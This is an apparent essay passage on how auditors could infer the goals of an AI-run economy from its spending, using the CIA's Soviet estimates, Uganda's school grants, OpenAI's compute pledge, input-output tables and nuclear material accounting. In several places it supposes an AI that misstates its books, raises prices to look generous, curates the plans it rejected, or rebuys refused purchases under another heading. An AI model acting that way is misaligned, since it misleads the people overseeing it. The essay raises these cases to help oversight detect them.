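AI agents haven't had budgets long enough for anyone to check what observers inferred from their spending. Governments have been spending for much longer, and evidence from a defector, a survey or an archive sometimes later shows which observers were right. The US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) studied the Soviet economy for four decades, partly to infer Soviet goals from spending. Max Millikan, the first head of its economic research office, wrote in 1951 that the work should help in "divining the intentions" of potential enemies, since their economic conduct was likely to reveal them. Noren describes the results in *CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Economy*.

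### Counting missiles and pricing them

The Soviet government hid most of what it spent on defence, so the CIA made its own estimate. Analysts counted troops, ships, aircraft and missile launchers, with growing help from satellites, and multiplied each count by a price. They seldom knew the Soviet price, so they often worked out what an American factory would charge for the same item and converted the figure into rubles, using the few goods whose prices they knew in both countries. They then divided the total by their estimate of Soviet gross national product.

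Until the mid-1970s this method gave a defence burden of about 6% to 8%, close to the American one. In May 1976 the CIA published new figures, in constant 1970 prices.

| | Earlier estimate | May 1976 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Spending in 1970, billion rubles | 29 | 40–50 |
| Spending in 1975, billion rubles | 34 | 55–60 |
| Growth per year | 3% | 4–5% |
| Share of national product | under 8% | 11–13% |

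According to Noren, about 90% of the increase in the estimate came from a better understanding of Soviet prices and costs. The estimate for 1970 rose by 16 billion rubles, taking the middle of the new range, and larger forces explained less than 2 billion of that. Soviet arms factories were less efficient than analysts had believed. If 100 missiles take 1 unit each from an economy of 1,400 units, the burden is about 7%. If the same missiles take 1.7 units each, the burden is about 12%, but the other side still faces 100 missiles.

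The revision was still evidence about Soviet priorities. A government that buys 100 missiles at the higher price gives up more for them, so it presumably wants them more. In the simplest case from choice theory, where an agent's budget share for a good equals the good's utility weight, the inferred weight on defence would rise from about 7% to 12%. This inference assumes that Soviet leaders knew what their missiles cost. They may not have, because official Soviet prices often differed from the cost of the resources used.

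### Opposite intentions from the same figures

Later in 1976, a panel of outside experts called Team B reviewed the official estimates of Soviet aims. Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) acknowledges that the organisers chose members known to take a more sombre view than the intelligence agencies did. The New York Review of Books called the revised spending share the most important new information the panel had. Team B concluded from it that defence had "an almost absolute first call on available resources". It believed that consumer needs had never held back Soviet strategic forces and were unlikely to do so.

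A CIA paper of 1977 drew nearly the opposite lesson. It expected Soviet defence spending to keep rising for the time being, but argued that a slowing economy might lead some Soviet leaders to favour reducing its growth. It thus treated the heavy burden, which others had taken as proof of determination, as a reason to expect second thoughts. In the official estimate of December 1976, the military intelligence services saw a Soviet programme for eventual world dominance, while State Department analysts saw an effort not to fall behind the United States.

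Team B's best criticism was that the CIA had been "mirror-imaging", or assuming that Soviet leaders thought like Americans. Team B pointed out that the official estimates had no documents showing that Soviet leaders weighed weapons against consumer goods as American politicians did. Mirror-imaging had caused serious errors before. In 1965, American analysts assumed that the Soviet Union wanted only enough long-range missiles for "a satisfactory deterrent" and predicted 500 to 800 launchers by mid-1970. The actual number was 1,371, as Garthoff recalls in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*. American analysts were also puzzled that the Soviet Union spent so heavily on air defences that American bombers could get past. Some guessed that the defences must secretly work against missiles. They had largely overlooked that Soviet planners also had to worry about the air forces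 of all their neighbours.

Team B replaced the CIA's assumptions with its own, which were harder to test. For example, it treated a lack of evidence that the Soviet Union was developing a new way to detect submarines as ominous. Under the law of likelihood, finding evidence and finding none can't both point to aggression. If an aggressive government would leave traces of such a project 60% of the time and a cautious one 30% of the time, finding traces favours aggression by 2 to 1, and finding none favours caution by 7 to 4. The Senate Intelligence Committee later complained that Team B reflected only one segment of opinion.

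### What later evidence showed

With the records largely declassified, Garthoff finds that virtually all of Team B's criticisms of the official estimate were wrong. For instance, Team B expected the Soviet Union to have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but the real number was 235. Its worst mistake was to describe a relentless build-up after growth had already slowed. In 1982, CIA analysts discovered that Soviet defence spending had grown by only about 2% a year since 1976, and that weapons purchases had hardly grown. By 1986, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Arms Growth Slows*, American agencies dated the slowdown to 1974, two years before Team B's assessment.

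The CIA missed the slowdown too. It kept forecasting growth of 4% to 5% because Soviet designers had so many weapons in development that spending seemed bound to rise. After analysts had the right numbers, they disagreed about the cause. Factories might have run into technical delays or shortages of energy and materials, or the leaders might have decided to spend less. Robert Gates, then the CIA's deputy director, suggested that the leaders may have thought the foreign threat was manageable and existing purchases were sufficient. The CIA never issued a draft paper that argued the slowdown was part of the five-year plan.

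Trachtenberg, in *The Soviet Economic Decline and Great Power Politics*, discusses the view that Soviet leaders were already retreating before Mikhail Gorbachev took over in 1985. On this view, they privately ruled out direct intervention in Poland in 1980–81 because it was beyond Soviet capabilities. If so, that decision was better evidence against Team B's reading than anything in the budget, though it might show only what they thought they could do.

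Nobody has settled how large the Soviet defence burden was. Harrison, in *How Much Did the Soviets Really Spend on Defence?*, examines a 1982 document that puts spending far above all previous estimates, but can't fully vouch for its authenticity. The size of the economy is also uncertain. Trachtenberg quotes a 1990 complaint that Americans had "hugely overestimated" it for 40 years. If the economy was a quarter smaller than the CIA thought, a burden estimated at 12% was really 16%.

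Outsiders studying an AI-run economy could make the same pricing mistake on a larger scale. They might count every data centre from orbit without knowing what it took to build one, especially if the AI's methods changed every few months. The AI would probably know its own costs better than Soviet planners knew theirs, so an observer who learned those costs could infer more from what it bought.

A share of total output can also hide which resources are scarce. The CIA reported in the mid-1980s that weapons purchases took no more than 7% of Soviet national product but over 25% of all machinery, which civilian industry badly needed. An AI that gave people 3% of output might be handing over most of its spare chips, or only things it had no other use for.

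### Steel now and plenty later

For most of its history, the Soviet Union put heavy industry ahead of consumption. Its leaders defended this, as a caring planner might, by saying that factories built now would make people richer later. In November 1958, Nikita Khrushchev promised that Soviet citizens would have the highest living standards in the world by 1970 at the latest.

The Soviet plan for 1959 to 1965 was supposed to increase investment, defence and consumption all at once, but it fell far short. In 1962 the government raised meat prices by 30%, put off promised tax cuts and reduced housing construction. Farm output per person was lower in 1965 than in 1958.

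Some of the leaders' other choices suggest that the promise was sincere. After Stalin died in 1953, his successor as premier, Georgi Malenkov, announced a shift towards consumer goods. That December, the CIA judged that the leaders meant it and would sharply reduce the growth of defence spending, and its later estimates showed that defence spending did fall. The CIA also recognised that consumption couldn't rise as planned without more investment in the factories that made consumer goods. Investment in those factories was therefore a sign of good faith in a way that a spending total alone was not.

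After the disastrous harvest of 1963, the Soviet government bought 11 million tons of wheat and flour abroad instead of leaving people to bear the whole shortage. Feeding people had suddenly become more expensive, and the leaders paid for it, whether out of concern for them or fear of unrest.

Soviet reinvestment didn't bring plenty, partly because machines needed workers. In the CIA's usual formula, 1% more capital might raise output by only 0.25%, so doubling the capital with the same workforce would raise output by about 19% (2^0.25 ≈ 1.19). A 1970 CIA study suggested that returns were falling even faster. An economy in which machines did all the work would escape this limit, so the Soviet disappointment is weak evidence that an AI's reinvestment would also disappoint.

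The Soviet case is more useful for studying what a planner does once investment stops yielding good returns. A planner who values consumption should then shift resources towards it, but Soviet leaders did so only intermittently. Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, told Congress in 1968 that they had moved resources from investment to defence and, to a lesser extent, consumption. But Gorbachev began his reforms by putting investment first again, which Noren calls a "costly mistake" because it neglected people's desire to live better. If it was a mistake, it tells us little about how much he cared about their living standards. The same choice would be harder to explain as a mistake if it were made by an AI that planned well.

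Khrushchev's promise at least had a deadline and a measure of success. People could ask for both from an AI that says its factories are for their later benefit. When Khrushchev's deadline came in 1970, he had been out of office for six years. An AI would probably still be there when its own deadline came, but people might have no way of holding it to account.

### An agency whose rejected plans are known

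CIA analysts saw what Soviet leaders bought but rarely what they had turned down. The economist Daniel McFadden had better evidence when he studied how the California Division of Highways chose freeway routes, because he could compare the routes it rejected with those it built. He set out the theory in 1975 and applied it in a second part, McFadden (1976), *The Revealed Preferences of a Government Bureaucracy*.

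The aim was to find a rule such that the agency behaved as if it were following it. In the kind of model for which McFadden became known, each option *i* has a value V_i, which adds up its features, such as construction cost and homes destroyed, each multiplied by a weight. The probability of choosing it is

P_i = e^(V_i) / Σ_j e^(V_j)

where the sum covers all the available options. An analyst looks for the weights that make the actual choices most probable. If two routes differ only in that one costs $10 million more and spares 200 homes, and the agency is equally likely to choose either, it acts as if sparing a home were worth $50,000. (These figures are invented.) McFadden used the approach to test what form of cost-benefit calculation the agency followed, how it valued indirect effects, and whether political influence mattered.

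The agency could have acted "as if" a home was worth $50,000 without any official believing it. Engineers might have wanted the cheapest route every time while local politicians fought to save every house, and the $50,000 weight would reflect how often each side won. The weight could still predict the next decision if the balance of power stayed the same, but it could be badly wrong about what anyone in the agency wanted. The same applies to an economy run by several AIs with different goals.

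An AI could give auditors a far longer list of rejected plans than any highway department could, with forecasts for each. But if the AI wrote the list, it could make its choices look as humane as possible by leaving out every plan that would have helped people for a small loss of growth. Auditors could address this by adding their own plans. If the AI rejected one that gave people much more for a trivial loss of growth, and did so without a good reason, auditors would learn more from that than from a long list of options the AI had picked.

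### Money that never reached the schools

Choosing a plan doesn't guarantee that anyone carries it out. In the mid-1990s, according to official statistics, Uganda devoted 20% of public spending to education, most of it to primary schools. One large programme paid schools a grant for each pupil to cover costs other than wages. *Local Capture* (Reinikka and Svensson, 2004) used a survey of primary schools to compare what they had received with what the central government had paid out for them.

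Between 1991 and 1995, schools received on average 13% of the grant money they were owed. Most received nothing, because local officials and politicians took the bulk of it. Reinikka and Svensson also found that schools in better-off communities got a larger share of their grants, so the programme favoured richer pupils even though it was meant to treat every pupil alike.

Someone who read only Uganda's national budget might have inferred that the government wanted to educate children. That could have been true of the ministers who wrote the budget, but the children got less than it suggested. A visitor who saw only the schools might have wrongly decided that nobody in the capital cared. The amount allocated is better evidence than the amount delivered of what the person who signs the budget intends, or wants others to believe, but whether people are better off depends on what is delivered.

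The government's response to the losses revealed more than its original budget did. It began publishing the monthly transfers to each district in newspapers, so that parents and head teachers could see what was due. A government content with the theft would have had little reason to do this, unless it was trying to satisfy foreign donors. The average share of the money reaching schools rose from about 20% in the mid-1990s to 80% in a repeat survey in 2001.

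The newspapers' share of the improvement is less certain. In later work, Reinikka and Svensson compared schools at different distances from a newspaper outlet, since head teachers near one were more likely to know the rules and payment dates. They concluded that publicity had reduced the theft. Other researchers rebuilt the data and confirmed this, along with a rise in enrolment, but couldn't confirm that pupils had learned more. In 2007 Paul Hubbard argued that publicity mattered but was one part of a larger set of financial and educational reforms. All sides accept that far more of the money was reaching the schools.

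At Uganda's early delivery rate of 13%, only 0.39 of the 3 units for people in the example ledger would arrive. Doubling the allocation would raise that to 0.78. Raising delivery to 80% would raise it to 2.4 without taking more from new capacity, but an observer who watched only the allocation would miss this larger improvement.

Ministers in Kampala may not have known where the money went until someone surveyed the schools. An AI that tracked every shipment could hardly claim not to know. If it reported 3 units for people year after year while most of them went elsewhere, the gap would be evidence about the AI as well as about whoever took the goods. How quickly it closed the gap after people pointed it out would be better evidence, unless it did so only because it had learned that they were watching deliveries.

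### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI far more capable than people. It promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. This was a striking commitment because every other team at an AI company wants computing power too.

Less than a year later, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team had never received that share, according to people familiar with its work. Quartz added that the company's leaders had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Leike said in posts quoted in Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI* that he had long disagreed with the company's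 leadership about its core priorities. A New Yorker investigation, summarised by Tech Brew in April 2026, put the team's share of computing power at around 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware.

OpenAI did not immediately respond to Quartz's questions. Sam Altman, its chief executive, replied publicly to Leike that the company had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it. When the New Yorker asked him about safety, Altman said that his "vibes" didn't match much of the traditional work on AI safety, but that OpenAI would still run safety projects, "or at least safety-adjacent projects". He did not explain the missing computing power in either answer.

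As worded, the pledge promised less than its headline figure suggested. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023, the team was due 20 units in total, or 5 a year if spread evenly. If the company had used 100 units in the first year and doubled its use each year, the team's 5 units would have been 5% of the total in the first year and about 0.6% in the fourth. A first-year share of 1% to 2% would still have been well short of that 5%. OpenAI might have meant to deliver most of the compute later, but it closed the team with more than three years to go. It could claim to have kept the promise only by counting safety work elsewhere in the company.

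People who took the announcement as evidence of OpenAI's priorities were therefore misled. It was easy to make and had immediate benefits. According to Laptop Mag's *A year ago today, OpenAI launched a bold four-year plan* (2024), it also invited researchers and engineers to apply for jobs. The refused requests were better evidence, because each refusal meant that someone had preferred another use of the same chips to the team's work. But they don't show that OpenAI's leaders placed no value on safety, since a company with a severe shortage of chips might value it a good deal and still refuse.

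The number of people working on a problem is another check. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported a former researcher's estimate that nearly half of the company's staff working on the safety of highly capable AI had left by that August. But if people leave because they can't get chips, their departures result from the decision about how to allocate chips, so the staffing and chip figures shouldn't count as independent evidence of what the leaders wanted.

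If an AI promised a fixed amount in a fast-growing economy, that amount would also become a smaller share of the economy over time. People negotiating with an AI would want a share of each year's output, and a say over which chips, land or power plants that share came from.

They would also need their own access to the records. The public learned of OpenAI's broken promise because employees resigned and talked to reporters, and the CIA's 1976 revision relied heavily on someone who had seen the Soviet military budget. An AI that ran its economy through copies of itself might never have an employee who wanted to leave, so its spending might never be disclosed this way.

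## Tracing output to its final use

Even if people had complete records of an AI-run economy, they would have to decide which of its products count as spending on people. In the example ledger, that share is 3 units out of 100, but actual goods aren't labeled "for people" or "for growth". An auditor would have to work out the human share from records of who made what and where it went.

### The categories in national accounts

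Governments already keep accounts that sort output by use, under rules set out in the United Nations' *System of National Accounts 2025*. Materials used up in production, such as a bakery's flour, count as intermediate goods. Everything else has a final use, which may be consumption, investment or export. Government spending can be consumption, such as a teacher's salary, or investment, such as a new school.

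An auditor could start by adding household consumption to the public services that people use individually, such as schools and clinics, and dividing the total by net output. Total consumption would be too broad, because an AI that ran the central bank could record a lot of its own computing as consumption. Singh (2025) explains in a presentation on the new rules that a central bank's costs in serving the population count as the bank's own final consumption.

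Dividing by gross output instead would give a different result. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) models an economy in which consumption falls from 89% to 74% of gross output as automation rises from zero to 0.25 on the model's scale. Much of the difference goes to replacing machines. As a share of net output, consumption falls only from nearly 100% to about 96%. People are still much worse off, because output also shrinks and they consume 26% less.

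The 2025 rules also subtract the depletion of natural resources from net domestic product. If an AI used up 10 units' worth of ore to produce the 100 units in the example ledger, net output would be 90 and the human share would rise from 3% to 3.3%, although nobody would receive anything more.

### Who uses a power plant

In the year the AI builds a power plant, the accounts record it as investment. Inspecting the plant wouldn't show whom it was for, and neither would a list of its customers, because a steelworks on the list might supply both hospitals and chip factories.

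Economists deal with this with input-output analysis, which Wassily Leontief founded in the 1930s. The Cabinet Office of Japan's *Modelling Applications of Input-Output Tables*, a bilingual edition of a chapter from a United Nations handbook, describes the method. The first step is to record how much of each product every industry uses per unit of output. Here are invented figures for an economy with two industries.

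| Input | To make one unit of energy | To make one unit of goods |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Goods | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Call this table A. Let *x* be the list of total outputs and *f* the list of final uses. Output has to cover both what industries use up and what final users receive, so

x = Ax + f

Solving for *x* gives

x = (I − A)⁻¹ f

where I is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The term (I − A)⁻¹, known as the Leontief inverse, equals I + A + A² + A³ and so on, with each power of A adding an earlier stage of production. One unit of goods takes 0.4 units of energy and 0.4 of other goods. Making those takes another 0.2 of each, the stage before that takes 0.1 of each, and the amounts keep halving. The total is 0.8 units of energy, half of which the goods factory never sees on its own bill. The same sums for energy give

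(I − A)⁻¹ = [1.2, 0.8; 0.2, 1.8]

with a semicolon between the rows. The first row shows the energy needed per unit of final energy and of final goods, and the second row shows the goods needed.

Now suppose that people's 3 units are 2 units of energy for their homes and 1 unit of goods, and that all 97 units of new capacity are goods, such as robots and turbines.

| Final use | Total energy needed | Total goods needed |
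|---|---|---|
| People: 2 energy, 1 goods | 2 × 1.2 + 1 × 0.8 = 3.2 | 2 × 0.2 + 1 × 1.8 = 2.2 |
| New capacity: 97 goods | 97 × 0.8 = 77.6 | 97 × 1.8 = 174.6 |
| Both | 80.8 | 176.8 |

About 4% of the energy here goes to serving people, and the other 96% goes into growth. Household meters would show people using 2 units out of 80.8, or 2.5%. The 4% also includes the energy used to make their goods and the energy used to supply energy. An observer who looked only at final sales might think the power plants worked entirely for people, because people are the only final buyers of energy.

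The example counts the replacement of worn-out machines as an input, which assigns people's goods their share of the wear. Standard tables count replacement as investment, so an auditor would have to reclassify it. The method also assumes that inputs stay in fixed proportions and that all of an industry's customers buy the same average product. A table that combined sandals and satellites under "goods" would attribute to sandals some of the energy used to make satellites.

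More detailed tables reduce that error, but each still covers only one year, so the auditor would have to repeat the calculation annually. If people's share of the energy rose from 4% to 40% over a decade, much of what the first year's accounts recorded as growth would have turned out to serve people.

### Items that fit either line

Tracing shows where products go, but someone still has to decide which destinations count as people's welfare. Suppose the 97 units of new capacity turn out to include 4 units of medical research, 5 of air defences, 10 of power grid and roads, and 2 of free tutoring and medical advice. Suppose also that 1 of the 3 units for people is entertainment that the AI persuaded them to want. A strict auditor and a generous one could then reach very different figures.

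| Item | Units | Strict audit | Generous audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption already in the human share | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Medical research | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Air defences | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Power grid and roads | 10 | 0.4 | 10 |
| Free tutoring and medical advice | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| **Human share of 100 units** | | **2.4%** | **24%** |

The generous figure is ten times the strict one, even though the AI's behavior is the same in both cases. A gap that large would undermine most of the evidence discussed so far. In the growth model, for example, a caring planner would need a very unusual attitude to consumption to give people 3%, but a considerably less unusual one to give them 24%.

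Spending on "medical research" could fund anything from a cancer trial to work on enzymes for making plastics. The subject of the research helps to classify it, but an AI might study human disease to control people. A better test is whether patients receive the resulting treatments once they are cheap to make, though the answer may take years to appear.

Statisticians have changed how they classify weapons. Under the 1993 rules, according to van de Ven (2022), military buildings and equipment counted as investment but weapons did not. The 2008 rules made weapons fixed assets too. In *How Accounting for War Became an Economic Tool*, onibaba compares this change to treating a warship like a bakery's oven instead of its paper bags. So 5 units of missiles would count as investment under the 2008 rules but not under the 1993 rules. The auditor needs to know what the missiles protect, which neither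 classification shows. Air defences around a city are more plausibly for people than air defences around a data centre, but this comparison doesn't help if the data centre is in the city.

The strict audit assigns people 0.4 of the 10 units of grid and roads because they use 4% of the energy. There are other reasonable ways to divide shared infrastructure. If the AI would have built the same grid without them, serving people took almost no extra output. If people would otherwise have needed their own 2-unit grid, sharing saved them up to 2 units. An auditor interested in the AI's goals should measure the extra output, since that is what the AI gave up for people.

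Goods that people have been persuaded to want raise a different problem, because sales figures don't show whether a product meets a need or creates one. The auditor could check whether people kept buying the entertainment after the AI stopped promoting it, or whether those who gave it up were glad they had. The promotion itself could count as investment, since the UN Statistics Division lists marketing assets, along with data, as newly recognised assets that may noticeably change GDP.

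Free tutoring could also appear as growth under the 2025 rules, which value data by what it costs to produce. An AI that learned from its pupils might record the lessons as the cost of collecting data. *Making AI Count* (Coyle and Poquiz, 2025) describes three ways to include free services in consumption instead: count what they cost to provide, ask people what they would accept to go without them, or use the price of a paid equivalent. If tutoring cost the AI 2 units but was worth 20 to the pupils, the 2 would be more useful for judging the AI's priorities, and the 20 for judging the effect on people's lives.

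### When the AI sets the prices

All of these calculations use prices to add unlike things together. The UN Statistics Division's *Consolidated List of Recommendations* defines the right price as one at which goods change hands "between two independent parties", or could be exchanged for cash. If one AI runs the farm, the shop and the robot factory, the only independent parties may be the people buying food, and they may have nowhere else to shop.

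Suppose the AI gives people the same goods as before but doubles their official price. The 3 units become 6, total output becomes 103, and the human share rises to 5.8%. At ten times the old price, the share would be 30 out of 127, or almost 24%. In both cases, people would have no more to eat than before. For an AI that wanted to look generous, raising prices would take far fewer resources than growing more food.

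Prices can also distort the tracing. In the energy example, suppose the AI charges households four times what it charges factories. The 2 units that people spend on energy then buy only as much as a factory would get for half a unit. When the tracing uses that quantity, people's goods and heating take 1.4 units of energy out of 79, or 1.8% instead of 4%, though the money ledger still shows 3 units for people.

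Physical units avoid this, because a kilowatt-hour is the same amount of energy whatever anyone pays for it. The Cabinet Office of Japan's chapter describes physical tables in which each product's output plus imports must equal the quantity that industries, households, investors and foreign buyers use. If the AI reported 1,000 tonnes of steel produced and 900 tonnes used or exported, the auditor could ask about the other 100, some of which might be in a warehouse. Aramendia (2022) distinguishes monetary, physical and mixed versions of energy analysis. A mixed table would suit this audit well, measuring electricity in kilowatt-hours and haircuts in money.

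Physical figures have to be checked against meters and records like any others, and they can't be added up into a single human share, because there is no useful sum of ten tonnes of gravel and a gram of vaccine. They also miss differences in quality, since a flat with clean air and a flat without it might use the same amount of concrete. An auditor could report several shares side by side, such as people's share of energy, farmland, chips and doctors' time (or its robotic equivalent). If people's share in money went up while all the physical shares stayed the same, the prices would be the first thing to investigate.

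### What today's statistics capture

Some of the necessary data already exist. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes accounts of income and spending, industries, and fixed assets (BEA 2026). It also derives total requirements tables, which are Leontief inverses for the American economy. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) assembles public figures on AI investment, companies' use of AI, robots, computing's energy demand, and changes in employment. These figures show how much AI there is in the economy, but not whom it serves.

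Coyle and Poquiz think official statistics will capture AI's effects poorly and late. They report that in May 2025 OpenAI had about 15.5 million subscribers to its standard paid service and an estimated 400 million weekly users, so about 96% of users had no such subscription to record. ChatGPT has many more users now, and additional free users widen the gap between users and subscribers.

Companies' purchases of AI are also hard to track. Statistical agencies usually combine AI services with other software, and surveys tend to record whether a firm uses AI, not how much it spends. In two British surveys, from 2023 and 2024, about a fifth of firms were using or testing AI. That fifth could include both a firm that tried a chatbot once and a firm that used one to do its purchasing. AI built into a search engine or an office program may not be recorded as an input at all.

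Even a perfect input-output table might not show a change in who makes the decisions. Coyle and Poquiz compare AI to the steam engine. Tables from the industrial revolution, had anyone compiled them, would have shown more engines and more cotton, but not the rise of the factory system. To see that, one would have needed to count factories and urban textile workers. Similarly, a firm may buy the same steel and sell the same cars after an AI takes over its investment decisions.

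Their proposals include surveys of how people use their time, records of individual prices, registers of AI businesses and tables that follow inputs across borders. They also suggest electricity output as a readily available indicator of AI use. Time use might be the most helpful of these for measuring the human share, because AI can make a service quicker and cheaper, so that measured output falls while people are better off. If an AI cut the price of medical advice by 90% and people got twice as much of it, spending on advice would fall by 80%, and an auditor who watched only spending would record a loss.

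### Wages are not consumption

The share of income that goes to workers is a tempting substitute for the human share, because governments already publish it. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, shows why the two could come apart. He assumes that computers can eventually do every kind of valuable work, given enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. In the simplest version of his model, output becomes

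Y = A(Q + H)

where Q is the economy's computing power, H is the amount of computing power it would take to replace all human work, and A (a number here, not the table above) is the output from one unit of either. Workers earn the value of the computing they save, so their share of income is H/(Q + H), which tends to zero as Q grows.

If human work is equivalent to 60 units of computing and computers supply another 40, workers receive 60% of income. If computers supply 5,940 units instead, workers receive 1%, but their wages in this example are unchanged. Restrepo proves more generally that total wages never fall below their level before such AI arrived, because a group of workers could always go back to producing in the old way. The proof requires computing power and human skill to be the only scarce inputs. If the workers also needed land, and data centres had raised its price, they might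 not be able to go back.

Labour's share of income does not determine how much people consume. If people owned all the computers and spent 70% of their income on consumption, the human share in the example would be 70%, even though labour's share was 1%. If they owned none and received no support, they could consume at most 1% of output. Restrepo suggests paying a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource and distributing the returns. Labour's share can also be larger than the human share, as when a government pays high wages and then taxes most of them away to build steelworks.

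Labour's share needs interpreting even as a measure of how workers are faring. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) notes the objection that much of the measured rise in capital's share reflects housing and companies' profit margins, not productive machines. An auditor who saw labour's share fall by five points would want to know how much of the fall came from housing and profit margins before blaming AI.

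### Losing influence without a takeover

So far the auditor has been looking for the goals of an AI that divides up the economy, but there might be no such AI. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that many ordinary decisions could together cause economies to stop serving people, without any AI trying to seize power.

The argument starts from why economies serve people now. Customers can get coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas earn money by supplying it, and customers have money because other people pay for their work. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP and labour receives about 60%. If AI does the work more cheaply, then by default income stops flowing to workers, and firms that keep people in charge of decisions lose ground to firms that don't. More and more spending then goes toward what companies and their machines need.

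The paper distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich or get richer but direct a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer afford necessities, perhaps because AI-run firms outbid them for land and energy. The share of the economy that people direct could be 3% in either case.

The ledger is weaker evidence of an AI's goals if owners' orders and competition could explain the spending. If a thousand companies were each run by an AI that faithfully carried out its owners' order to expand, together they might put 97% of net output into new capacity, although no AI chose or wanted that figure. Replacing every AI with a more caring one might change little if the orders and the competition stayed the same.

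One objection is that the owners are people, who will eventually want to spend their profits. That could keep the human share high for a long time, at least for those who own something. But owners may still lose influence if other people's or AIs' wealth grows faster. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position and lost power to entrepreneurs. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) considers an economy in which AIs respect human property and accumulate capital of their own. In that economy, people keep what they have, but their share of the total gradually shrinks towards zero.

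Another objection is that governments could tax the companies and support everyone else. The authors reply that this moves the problem to the state, since a government that lives on taxes from AI has less need for its citizens' work or consent, and they compare it to states that live on oil revenue. This danger is not a certainty. Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy, though its government still depends on taxpayers and on people to staff its army and police.

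*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including this one, for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI while people lose influence. If unemployed customers stopped buying, companies might have less money for data centres, and progress could stall before people had lost much control. Demand from other AI-run companies might replace those sales, but the case for gradual disempowerment depends on that happening.

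Kulveit and colleagues propose several indicators that would help to settle such questions, including AI's share of GDP as a category separate from labour and capital. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) describes AI as resembling labour in production and capital in ownership, which makes its share hard to define. If a firm pays 30 units in wages, 60 to the owners of its chips and 10 to the developer of its AI, the AI share could be 10% or 70%, depending on whether the chip owners' income counts. In either case, people might own every company involved. The share would measure how much work AI does, but not who decides what the income is used for.

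Two other proposed indicators come closer to that: the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and the amount AI spends without supervision. Both depend on what counts as supervision. A manager who approves 5,000 purchases in an eight-hour day has less than six seconds for each. It would be more useful to record how often people refuse a purchase, and whether the AI then buys something similar under another heading. Anthropic's shop made a similar substitution when it replaced some of its discounts with refunds and store credits.

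A high human share can't replace these measures, since people can be rich and have no say. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats such a loss of influence as permanent only if people also have no realistic means of reversing it. Annual statistics can't establish that, because if people never object, the statistics look the same whether or not they could reverse the loss. An auditor would learn more by finding cases where people demanded a change that would slow growth, such as closing a polluting plant or moving 5 units from robots to housing, and checking whether the next year's output went where they had asked.

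## Checking the accounts against physical records

An AI that ran an economy would probably also keep its books, and it could misstate them. Tracing output to its final use wouldn't expose this, because false accounts can be consistent with each other. Auditors would need measurements that the AI didn't make and records that it couldn't change. Nuclear inspectors have worked on a similar problem for decades, since the governments and companies that report how much plutonium they hold might hide some of it.

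### Material unaccounted for

The US Department of Energy's *Material unaccounted for* gives the basic sum:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the stock at the beginning of a period, X is what came in, Y is what went out, and PE is the stock physically measured at the end. The part in brackets is the stock that should be there according to the books, so MUF, the material unaccounted for, is the shortfall. In a store of separate items, MUF should be zero, and any other value needs investigating. In a plant that processes material in bulk, some discrepancy is normal because no measurement is exact.

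Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,900 kg and measures 590 kg at the end. It should have 600 kg, so 10 kg is missing. If the totals for receipts and shipments have a typical error of 0.5%, each is off by about 40 kg. Independent errors partly cancel, so the combined error is about √(40² + 40²), or 56 kg, and a gap of 10 kg is little evidence of a real loss. Inspectors who raised the alarm only at twice this combined error would ignore any gap under 112 kg.

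In January 2003 Japanese officials disclosed that a plant at Tokai had extracted 206 kg less plutonium than expected since 1977. The shortfall was about 3% of the 6.9 tonnes the plant had extracted, but enough for 25 bombs, according to Dawn. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects such plants, blamed poor measurement of material that had gone into waste and remained confident that nobody had diverted any plutonium, according to UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*. By April the government had found a computational error that accounted for most of the gap, leaving 59 kg, according to The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003). That was under 1% of the total but still enough for seven bombs.

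Larger plants make the problem worse. The campaign group WISE International calculates that inspectors would struggle to notice the loss of 1% of the plutonium from Japan's Rokkasho plant at full capacity, enough for a bomb every four to six weeks. The IAEA therefore sets its goals in absolute terms. Its glossary defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, and a "detection time" as the longest a diversion may go unnoticed.

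Keeping records for longer helps to some extent. CNIC's *Data*, a Japanese citizens' group's notes on the country's plutonium, warns that yearly gaps can each fall below a significant quantity and exceed it in total. In the plant above, someone who took 60 kg every year would look unremarkable in any one year. After nine years they would have taken 540 kg, while independent measurement errors would have grown only threefold, to about 170 kg. (A scale that always read slightly wrong would produce the same pattern as a thief.)

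This works much less well in an economy that doubles every year. If the errors and the thefts double along with output, the latest year outweighs all the earlier ones combined. The thefts add up to at most twice the latest year's theft, and the errors to about 1.15 times the latest year's error, so adding up the years raises the ratio of theft to error by a factor of at most 1.73. If someone took the same proportion as the thief above, the total stolen would never reach twice the typical error, however long the inspectors kept records.

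### The same sum for computing power

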